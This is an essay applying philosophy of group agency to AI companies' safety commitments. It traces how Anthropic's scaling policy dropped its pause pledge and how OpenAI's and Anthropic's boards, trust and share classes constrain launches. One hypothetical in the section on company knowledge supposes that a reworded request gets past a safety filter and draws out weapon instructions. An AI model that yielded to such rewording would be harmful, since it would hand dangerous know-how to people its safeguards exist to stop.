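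Bratman's theory allows for a remedy, because a procedure can produce an aim along with an action. The medical company might decide to send supplies *in order to alleviate suffering*, and its later activity would then have to respond to that aim. Bratman calls this "induced teleology". If the AI company adopted its policy in order to prevent mass-casualty attacks, the executive could no longer present the liability contract as a form of S.

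### A safety policy adopted for reputation

Brown argues that stating an aim is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on it. She first imagines two companies that adopt the same green policy without specifying its purpose. One always puts profit first, and the other has a record of accepting lower returns for the sake of the environment. Intuitively, only the second adopts the policy for the reasons that make it right and deserves praise for doing so. A company can therefore have a reason that it never stated through its procedures.

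Her next example is a profit-driven oil company that decides to reduce its activity in a river delta to protect birds. It adopted this aim to attract green customers and investors. The investors monitor the results, so the company makes sure the birds benefit. Its activity responds to the stated aim, as Bratman requires, but the company is still acting for profit.

Suppose an AI company similarly adopts the example policy "to protect the public" because large customers prefer careful suppliers. The customers hire experts to attack S, so the company builds a version of S that works. As long as customers can check, the company will behave much like one that wants to protect people. But if its own testers find a danger that no customer could detect, it will have a reason to delay the launch only if it fears that someone will leak the finding, whereas a company that cares about the public would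 have a reason to delay anyway.

Bratman might reply that we can identify a company's reason from the pattern of its decisions when protection and reputation conflict. Brown herself relies on such a record to distinguish the two green companies. But a record seems to be evidence of a company's reason, not what makes it the reason, and a young company that has never faced such a conflict has no record.

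Counting the members' reasons doesn't work well either. We could say that a company acts for a reason when 70 per cent of the relevant members support the action for that reason, but Brown asks why the threshold should be 70 and not 71. Whether a company deserves blame shouldn't depend on an arbitrary figure. She also discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of sixty museum guards who all believe, with good grounds, that one of the guards is planning a theft. Twenty suspect Albert, twenty suspect Bernard and twenty suspect Cecil. The group seems justified in its belief although no single ground has majority support. Similarly, sixty testers could agree that S doesn't work when three groups of twenty have each found a different flaw.

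We could instead count every guard's grounds as the group's grounds. Brown argues that we would then have to treat any member's reasons as the institution's own, which leads to difficulties over evidence. In *Group Belief for a Reason*, Brown defends the alternative view that a group can believe something for a reason even if none of its members believes it for that reason.

### What a company can be said to know

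A rule of procedure can produce a judgment as well as a decision to act. If the release committee finds that a model is below T, the staff will plan on that basis. Bratman says that the company then *accepts* that the model is below T, but he grants that accepting a claim isn't always believing it, because practical interests can affect what an institution accepts. An oil company's profits, for example, may influence what it accepts about climate change. An acceptance counts as a belief only if it is closely tied to the evidence. So if the committee would have placed the model above T had the launch been worth less money, the company accepts the finding without believing it.

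To apply this test, we need to know what counts as the company's evidence, and Brown objects that Bratman doesn't explain this. Brown gives most attention to the "pooled" view, on which an institution has a piece of evidence if and only if at least one of its members has it. An institution's evidence can't simply be whatever it feeds into its procedures, because the oil company might exclude solid findings about the climate and admit fringe theories. It also can't be only the evidence that every member has, because a government still has evidence of a cyberattack if one minister missed the briefing.

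Suppose that on Monday two members of the evaluation team discover that a reworded request gets past S and makes a model give full instructions for a weapon. On Tuesday the release committee, which has not heard about this, approves the model. On the pooled view, the company released the model while it had evidence of the danger.

Brown's main counterexample is a university department in which one member sexually harasses another and neither tells anyone. Both know what happened, so on the pooled view the department has evidence of it. But the department has excellent procedures for dealing with harassment and is committed to using them, so it seems wrong to say that it had the evidence and did nothing. If nobody had reported the harassment, Brown thinks the department might still lack the evidence even if there were several victims and most members knew of the harassment and knew that the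 others knew.

The pooled view has other problems. If one tester has good grounds for thinking that S works and another has good grounds for thinking it doesn't, the company's evidence may include both claims. Many philosophers also hold that an agent's evidence includes only what the agent believes, and a company doesn't necessarily believe there is a flaw just because one tester knows about it.

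Unlike the two people in the department, who learned of the harassment because they were personally involved, the evaluation team was looking for flaws on the company's behalf. If the team logged the result on Monday, it is natural to say that the company had the evidence and the committee failed to consult it. If the team found the flaw ten minutes before the vote and was still writing it up, the company probably didn't have the evidence yet.

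Brown's example also depends on the department having good procedures. Suppose the AI company had told its testers not to put anything alarming in writing, or had shown the committee only a one-page summary from the product team. We might still say the company didn't know about the flaw, but we could blame it for arranging not to know. What a company knows therefore depends partly on the reporting lines that carry evidence upward.

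Brown concludes that philosophers should explore an approach Bratman set aside, attributing plans and attitudes directly to institutions. The company's evidence would then not have to be constructed from its members' evidence, but defenders of this approach would still have to explain when a tester's finding becomes the company's. The example policy requires S to be in place whatever the committee believes, so if S doesn't work, Tuesday's release breaks the policy. What the company knew on Tuesday affects whether it broke the policy deliberately, through negligence or by bad luck.

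## When a company may change its mind: Anthropic's scaling policy

The company breaks the example policy if its release committee ships a model that passes T while S doesn't work, unless the board has already repealed the policy, even if only the day before. Bratman's rules of procedure explain how a company can repeal a policy properly. But customers, regulators and new employees may have relied on the policy, and following the right procedure doesn't by itself answer their complaint. Whether that complaint is justified depends on whether the company had only told them its plans or had also given up the freedom to change them.

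### Reports, avowals and pledges

Pettit distinguishes three ways of telling people about an attitude by the excuses each leaves open. Suppose an executive tells a customer, "I intend to hold this model back until the filter works", and then releases it without the filter. If the executive was only *reporting* an intention, they have two excuses. They can say they misread their own mind, as people misread the minds of others, and never had the intention. Or they can say they had it and later changed their mind. Both excuses are easy to make, so the speaker risks little by reporting an intention, and the customer has little reason to rely on the report.

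An executive who *avows* the intention can't later excuse a failure to act by saying they misread their own mind. If they *pledge* it, they can't excuse the failure by saying they changed their mind either. A speaker with fewer excuses has more to lose by failing to act, which makes their words more credible. Pettit uses "commitment" here as game theorists do, to mean staking something on one's words. His account explains why others would believe the speaker, whereas Gilbert's theory of joint commitment explains what the parties owe one another.

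People may wonder whether they know their own minds well enough to make an avowal, but a group agent doesn't have this problem, because its authorised voice creates its attitudes by stating them. If the board has the authority to set release policy, the company can't later claim that the board misjudged what the company intended. On Pettit's account, whatever the authorised voice says about the group's attitudes is therefore at least an avowal. An engineer who tells a friend that the company would never ship without S is only reporting on the company and may be wrong.

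Pettit thinks a group can pledge its intentions but not its beliefs or desires. A company can't pledge to keep believing that a model is below T, because a new test might show otherwise. It can pledge to wait for S if it expects a large enough benefit from others being confident that it will wait. The prospect of that benefit, and of showing that its word can be trusted, must then be enough to sustain the intention. The company may also make the pledge conditional on what others do.

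Suppose a company's reputation for keeping its pledge to delay launches is worth $300 million, and a three-month delay would cost it $200 million in sales. The company has good reason to keep the pledge. If a rival brings out a similar model and the cost of delay rises to $500 million, waiting would cost more than the reputation is worth. The company may also have received some of the pledge's benefits already, such as staff who joined because of it or customers who signed long contracts. So the company may break a pledge that was credible when it was made, just when a launch becomes most valuable.

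### The pause in the 2023 policy

Anthropic's safety framework is the best known to have changed in this way. The first version, Anthropic (2023), sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate themselves. For each level, the company listed the measures it needed before training or storing such a model and those it needed before anyone used it.

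Anthropic wrote that its commitment to this scheme "implies that we commit to pause" scaling, hold back new models, or both, if its progress in scaling ever ran ahead of the safety measures that the relevant level required. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The commitment therefore went further than the example policy, which restricts only releases.

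"Implies" is a slightly evasive word for such a large undertaking, and Anthropic used similar wording in the announcement, which said the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety work falls behind. But the policy also set out how the pause would work. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer. A model that narrowly avoided the trigger at one test could grow only fourfold before the next, so the company should still catch it before it became dangerous.

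If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test had triggered too early, the company would write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined that level and built the containment measures for it. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. On Bratman's account, a company that intends to pause if necessary has to adopt means of this kind.

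The board of directors had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The company expected most changes to be incremental and would record each one in the document before it took effect.

Anthropic also said it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. It did not accept ordinary competition as an excuse, and explained in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

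Readers had reason to expect either that Anthropic would keep its commitments or that it would change them. The policy contained a detailed plan for stopping, with a narrow exception. But in the announcement, Anthropic called the commitments a "current best guess" and predicted that it would almost certainly need to correct its course.

### How the pause left the text

Anthropic made the policy more flexible well before it removed the pause. Its record of updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses that the company found when it reviewed the policy's first year. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. It also extended the interval for testing improvements made after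 training from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped the commitment to define the tests for each level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Version 2.2, of May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. Each of these changes came with a plausible reason, and none removed the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

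The second version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also widened the exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. A footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The exception in the first version had required something close to an imminent catastrophe.

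Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule without needing to use the exception for careless competitors.

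| Versions | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay deployment | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not train or deploy the model | A competitor passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors | The end of those situations |

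The rule for amending the policy barely changed. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so the public had no advance notice.

### What replaced the pause

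Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections or better ones. The example policy concerns roughly this kind of threshold, so Anthropic has kept a large part of it. But as Williams and Freund point out, it's unclear whether the company would pause if it found it couldn't meet even these commitments.

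The change matters more at higher capability levels. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for these models includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of AI development inside the company, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

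These plans come with two new kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on in public. Anthropic (2026), the post explaining the change, says that these goals aren't "hard commitments", but in the policy the company promises to try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of the company's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. In many cases, a commitment to give this explanation has replaced the company's commitment to stop. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the responsible officer decide.

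The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay as needed until it either can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Separately, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

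In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps this passage, which says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. Anthropic described the addition as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. But every company has that freedom, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company that kept going had strongly considered stopping.

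The definition of "highly capable", which determines when the two commitments to delay apply, also changed. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The second test requires the rate of progress to roughly double. In the policy's example, the baseline is a ninefold improvement in a year from computing power and algorithms together. Doubling that rate means fitting two years' progress into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement.

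The July version clarified that AI tools don't meet the second test if they only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress relative to that slower path, but the test wouldn't be met because the rate would be the same as before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. The definition seems reasonable for that purpose, but it means that AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research before either commitment to delay applied.

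### The argument over the change

Anthropic gave three reasons the old structure had become unworkable. First, the policy's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, the highest levels might require security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described its top security standard as "currently not possible" and probably dependent on help from national security agencies.

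The company could have kept the old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also said the old policy had worked in some respects, since the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a separate post. Williams and Freund report a further justification for the change. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to pause, its staff have a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Without a forced pause, they can describe the danger more honestly. This is a serious point, because the old policy relied on Anthropic's own judgment of its models. But the new policy doesn't completely remove the incentive, since declaring a model highly capable can still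 oblige Anthropic to delay if it is in the lead.

Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more favourable as they studied the policy. They see three options for a company that can't build adequate safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

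Williams and Freund's analysis still contains a strong case against the change. The old commitment discouraged Anthropic from releasing an inadequately protected model, because everyone would have seen the company break its word. A real pause would also have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies a release would attract less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. If the problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They suggest it could also have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

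Some critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic treated the old one. They say employees had described the policy to them as binding, and people had made career decisions because of it. These critics expected the company to adjust its thresholds and tests, but not to remove the consequence of crossing the thresholds. Defenders reply that the company always called the policy a living document, and some have asked for specific examples of who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund agree with much of Anthropic's reasoning, but say the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

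The exception gives the company only a partial defence. Williams and Freund conclude that the old commitments were always conditional in principle. That describes the 2024 version well, but the 2023 version contained only the exception for an extreme emergency, along with a warning that other companies' dangerous models were no excuse. People who relied on the policy in its first year could reasonably have expected Anthropic to stop even if an ordinary competitor didn't.

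### Whether the old policy was a pledge

The board had approved the policy, so on Pettit's account Anthropic had at least avowed an intention to pause, and it can't use the excuse that it was mistaken about its plans in 2023. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic also gave up the excuse of having changed its mind, because the same document contained both the words "we commit" and a procedure for changing the commitment.

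One way to reconcile the two is to read Anthropic's pledge as a promise to follow whatever policy was in force and to change it only through the stated procedure. If the board approved version 3.0 after consulting the trust, the company kept that promise. This reading fits the amendment rule, but it gives outsiders very little assurance, because a company that pledges only to follow its current policy can always avoid breaking the pledge by changing the policy first.

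On the other reading, Anthropic pledged to pause, and the amendment procedure existed to improve the thresholds and safeguards. The expectation that most changes would be incremental supports this, as does the later phrase "a public commitment not to train or deploy". Pettit's argument that people and groups make some pledges tacitly could also help the critics. On his account, if everyone assumes that a company will keep its promises and tell the truth, and the company doesn't object, its silence counts as agreement. He is discussing widely shared social norms, so applying this to one company's policy takes a further step. But if Anthropic knew that many people took the pause as a promise and didn't correct them, it is harder for the company to rely on a clause about updates.

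Normally only the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it, so it matters who Anthropic's pledge was to. Anthropic has said that it hoped the policy would encourage competitors to adopt similar ones and inform new laws, so it wanted other companies and governments to take it seriously. It also wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for a launch. But the board could change the policy after consulting a trust, and none of the competitors, officials or employees who had relied on it had to agree.

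Gilbert's account is more favorable to the company. If the directors and executives were the parties to a joint commitment, they could rescind it together without the public's agreement. But if an authorized manager assured a recruit that the company would pause, and the recruit accepted the job on that understanding, the two may have made an agreement that the board couldn't cancel alone. A casual remark from a future colleague would not create such an agreement.

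On Bratman's account, the board's decision ended the company's intention to pause, just as an earlier decision had created it. Under his norm of stability, we can still ask whether the company had good reason to reconsider. The first version of the policy had already mentioned careless competitors, so they were not a new discovery in 2026. The ambiguity of the tests and the loss of political interest were newer and are better reasons for a change of mind. But commercial pressure makes it difficult to tell whether a company has learned something or given in to temptation.

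The critics' best argument rests on the moral principle that Bratman relies on, that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created. The principle can apply even if Anthropic never used the word "promise" or made an agreement with anyone. Anthropic could answer that it had warned everyone to expect revisions, and that it changed the policy before a pause was due, so nobody had yet suffered from the missing safeguards. That is a good answer to a competitor or a legislator, who could still adjust their plans, but it is less satisfying to someone who had already turned down another job because of the policy.

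### Conditional commitments

A company that makes its commitment depend on what others do may still be firmly committed. Under one version of the example policy, the company will wait for S unless a competitor has released a comparable model without it. If none has, the company's leaders must wait even if they would prefer not to. Under another version, the company will wait for S unless its leaders decide that waiting would be unwise, which doesn't limit what they can do.

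The first version works because the leaders don't control the condition and other people can check it. If the policy said "unless a competitor is *likely* to release a comparable model", the leaders could much more easily persuade themselves that the condition was met. Anthropic's 2024 exception had some of this weakness, since it covered competitors that were merely about to pass a threshold. The 2023 emergency clause also depended on judgment, but the company would have had to consult governments before using it.

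It also matters what the company must do when nobody is sure whether the condition holds. Under the 2024 policy, the restrictions applied unless Anthropic could point to a competitor that justified lowering them. Under the current appendix, the two commitments to delay apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. The results for a company with a highly capable model look like this:

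| Situation | Does the appendix require Anthropic to delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Yes, until it can show that it has contained the risk or it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model is careful | Yes, until its precautions at least match theirs |
| One competitor with such a model is careless | No |
| Nobody outside the competitors knows how careful they are | Probably not, although Anthropic says it will use its best judgment |

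Strong evidence about *all* competitors is hard to get. Suppose three other companies have highly capable models, and Anthropic is 90 per cent confident that each has adequate safeguards. If these judgments are independent, it can be only about 73 per cent confident that all three do. With five competitors, the figure falls to 59 per cent. So the commitment could fail to apply even when every competitor has adequate safeguards, because Anthropic can't verify that they do.

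Two companies with clauses like this could also wait for each other forever. Each would delay if it had strong evidence that the other was careful, but neither would have a reason to take the first expensive step. Velleman's exchange of "I will if you will" raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's answer is that it intends to invest in safety and demonstrate this in ways that others can check. If a competitor had a similar clause, such a demonstration could trigger it, and the competitor's response could then bind Anthropic. But one company would still have to move first without a guarantee, and Anthropic now says it can't commit to doing that at the highest levels.

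Even a well-written condition offers little protection if the company can delete it just before a launch. The board could agree to give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard, or to apply a weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the change. It would keep its power to amend the policy, because a company that could never correct a badly placed threshold would be worse at managing danger. If a model passes T in March and S won't be ready until June, a repeal proposed in March under the six-month rule would take effect in September, too late to let the company launch the model without S. The directors would have to decide on such changes before they knew which model they wanted to release.

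## Boards, trusts and investors: who can override a policy

A rule requiring six months' notice protects the example policy only while the directors who support it keep their seats. Shareholders who want an earlier launch can elect a new board, which can repeal both the notice rule and the policy. To judge how firm a policy is, an outsider therefore needs to know who chooses the directors, what duties they owe and to whom, and who can sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give some of this power to people who don't profit from a launch.

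### What directors owe and who can enforce it

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and can enforce the directors' duties of care and loyalty by voting them out or suing them. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, such a board aims to maximise value for shareholders. But this doesn't oblige it to launch every profitable model. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. If the board holds a model back for eight weeks because a disaster could ruin the company, a shareholder who loses money is unlikely to win a lawsuit. The rule also protects a board that launches a model after carefully studying the danger.

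Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so a board that gave safety 20 per cent and one that gave it 60 per cent could both claim to comply. Courts apply the deferential business judgment rule to how directors balance these interests, and only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over it. Many scholars therefore doubt that this corporate form constrains directors. Some consider it nearly redundant, because directors of ordinary corporations can already take the public into account.

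A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. When a nonprofit controls a for-profit company, the nonprofit's directors can put that purpose ahead of the interests of the company's investors. Usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, doesn't let donors sue.

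| Legal form | What directors must serve | Who can sue to enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders' interests | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | A balance of shareholders, affected people and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with 2 per cent or $2 million of the shares |
| Nonprofit that controls a company | The charitable purpose | Its directors and the attorney general |

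A person injured by a dangerous model may have an ordinary claim for damages, but none of these forms lets that person sue the directors for neglecting the public.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more money, it set up for-profit subsidiaries that sold equity to investors and gave it to staff. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation. OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to a hundred times their investment and advised them to think of the money as something like a donation. Few directors had more legal freedom to put safety before profit, since they owed no duty to investors and no shareholder could vote them out.

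In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later explained that the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. According to the law professor Jesse Fried and the researcher Idan Reiter, safety concerns were apparently part of the reason. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) argues that the dismissal nearly wiped out the company and its investors.

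About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power. Altman had said earlier that year that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Other investors were pulling out of deals that would have let employees sell their shares, and some considered valuing their own stakes at zero. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and all but one of the original directors eventually left.

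The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but the staff could defeat the decision without showing that the vote was invalid. On Pettit's account, a group agent depends on its members' acquiescence, and nine in ten of OpenAI's employees threatened to withdraw theirs by quitting. For a few days, OpenAI couldn't carry out the decision without destroying itself. The decision also failed Bratman's test for an institution's intention, because it didn't guide what the staff did next.

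Staff wouldn't necessarily defeat every decision they disliked. Few engineers would resign because the board had postponed a launch by eight weeks, and a board that explained its reasons would probably meet less resistance than one that removed a popular chief executive without warning. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that the nonprofit's directors were too far from daily work to sense how the staff and Microsoft would react. The case is better evidence about drastic interventions than about routine ones. However, a board that can't credibly threaten to dismiss the chief executive will find it harder to enforce a delay that the chief executive opposes.

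### What the foundation can do now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. In a summary of their paper, Fried and Reiter explain that the foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety and security, and on those matters the company's directors must ignore investors' interests.

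The foundation's committee is a stronger formal check than OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership can override. If a model had passed T, S had failed its tests and the chief executive still wanted to launch, the committee could stop the release. But the foundation has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so nearly the same people would approve a launch for the company and review it for the foundation.

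The Harvard Law Review chapter cites evidence that, in companies owned by foundations, keeping the foundation's directors somewhat separate from the company's management helps protect the mission from commercial motives. It also cites studies suggesting that these companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards should make the directors well informed and closely involved, but they provide little separation.

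Fried thinks the directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. He told Fortune that he expected nothing drastic from the current directors, but that a structure also has to work with less congenial successors (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried considers this a minor change, because the state attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and security. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

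Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a rival, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from the technology. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. Since donors can't enforce the directors' duties in Delaware, the attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can hold the nonprofit to its purpose. They could object if the foundation abandoned its safety role, but they are poorly placed to judge whether S is good enough for a launch next week.

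### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's structure grew out of its early choice to be a nonprofit, whereas Anthropic was already a company when it designed its own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

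The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect directors but pays nothing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley et al., 2023) explains that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

Holding a majority of board seats doesn't guarantee winning a vote, because some of those seats may be vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May, and that Anthropic's chief executive could break ties. If the three directors the trust had elected had opposed a launch and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a director himself, could have approved it with a casting vote. The trustees could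 have prevented this by filling the vacancy.

By late October the trust had four members and one empty seat. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. Their varied careers may make the members hard for Anthropic to pressure, but because they serve one-year terms and several joined recently, they may also take time to learn how the company works.

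*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The company must give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the board consults them before changing the company's scaling policy. If they thought a change was reckless, they could replace the directors they had elected, and the new majority could reverse it. But this would probably take too long to stop a release that the board had already approved.

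### The clause that can end the trust

Stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders, while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. Stockholders can use it to remove both the trust and the directors it elected. Anthropic hasn't published the full details, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that a low enough threshold could leave the trustees with little real power. The override clause isn't in Anthropic's charter, and loops found that the charter requires the trust's consent to convert its stock into ordinary shares. loops concluded that the override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

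The threshold matters because stockholders have the most reason to use the clause when the trust is doing what its designers intended. If the trustees' directors hold back an extremely profitable model because S doesn't work, stockholders have more to gain from ending the trust than they would in an ordinary year. The directors would know this when they voted, so the clause could make them agree to a launch they thought unwise, even if nobody ever used it.

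The agreement also lets the company sue to enforce the trust's terms, and gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. The Harvard Law Review chapter describes this as curious for a body meant to check the pursuit of profit. Stockholders have little reason to sue trustees who let the company take profitable risks, though they might sue trustees who harmed it.

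### After Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its stock-market filing on 1 June 2026 and published the filing on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares rose when trading began on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

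Selling shares to the public usually gives investors more influence over a company. Anthropic designed its share classes to prevent this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes, four of which affect who controls the company:

- Class A is the stock the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class T is the trust's single share, which elects and removes a majority of the board.
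- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders and has votes only on certain limited matters.

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. The fifth class, N, mostly belongs to business partners such as Amazon and Google and normally has no votes. The filing warns that people who buy Class A stock will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in Anthropic, but they would keep their votes because the Class F share is separate.

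This changes who could use the kill switch. If the clause counts votes in the same way as an ordinary resolution, other stockholders together hold at most 49.9 per cent and can't reach a simple majority without the founders' share. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree, because the share's votes then follow the split among Class A holders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the clause now protects the trust from outside investors but not from the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

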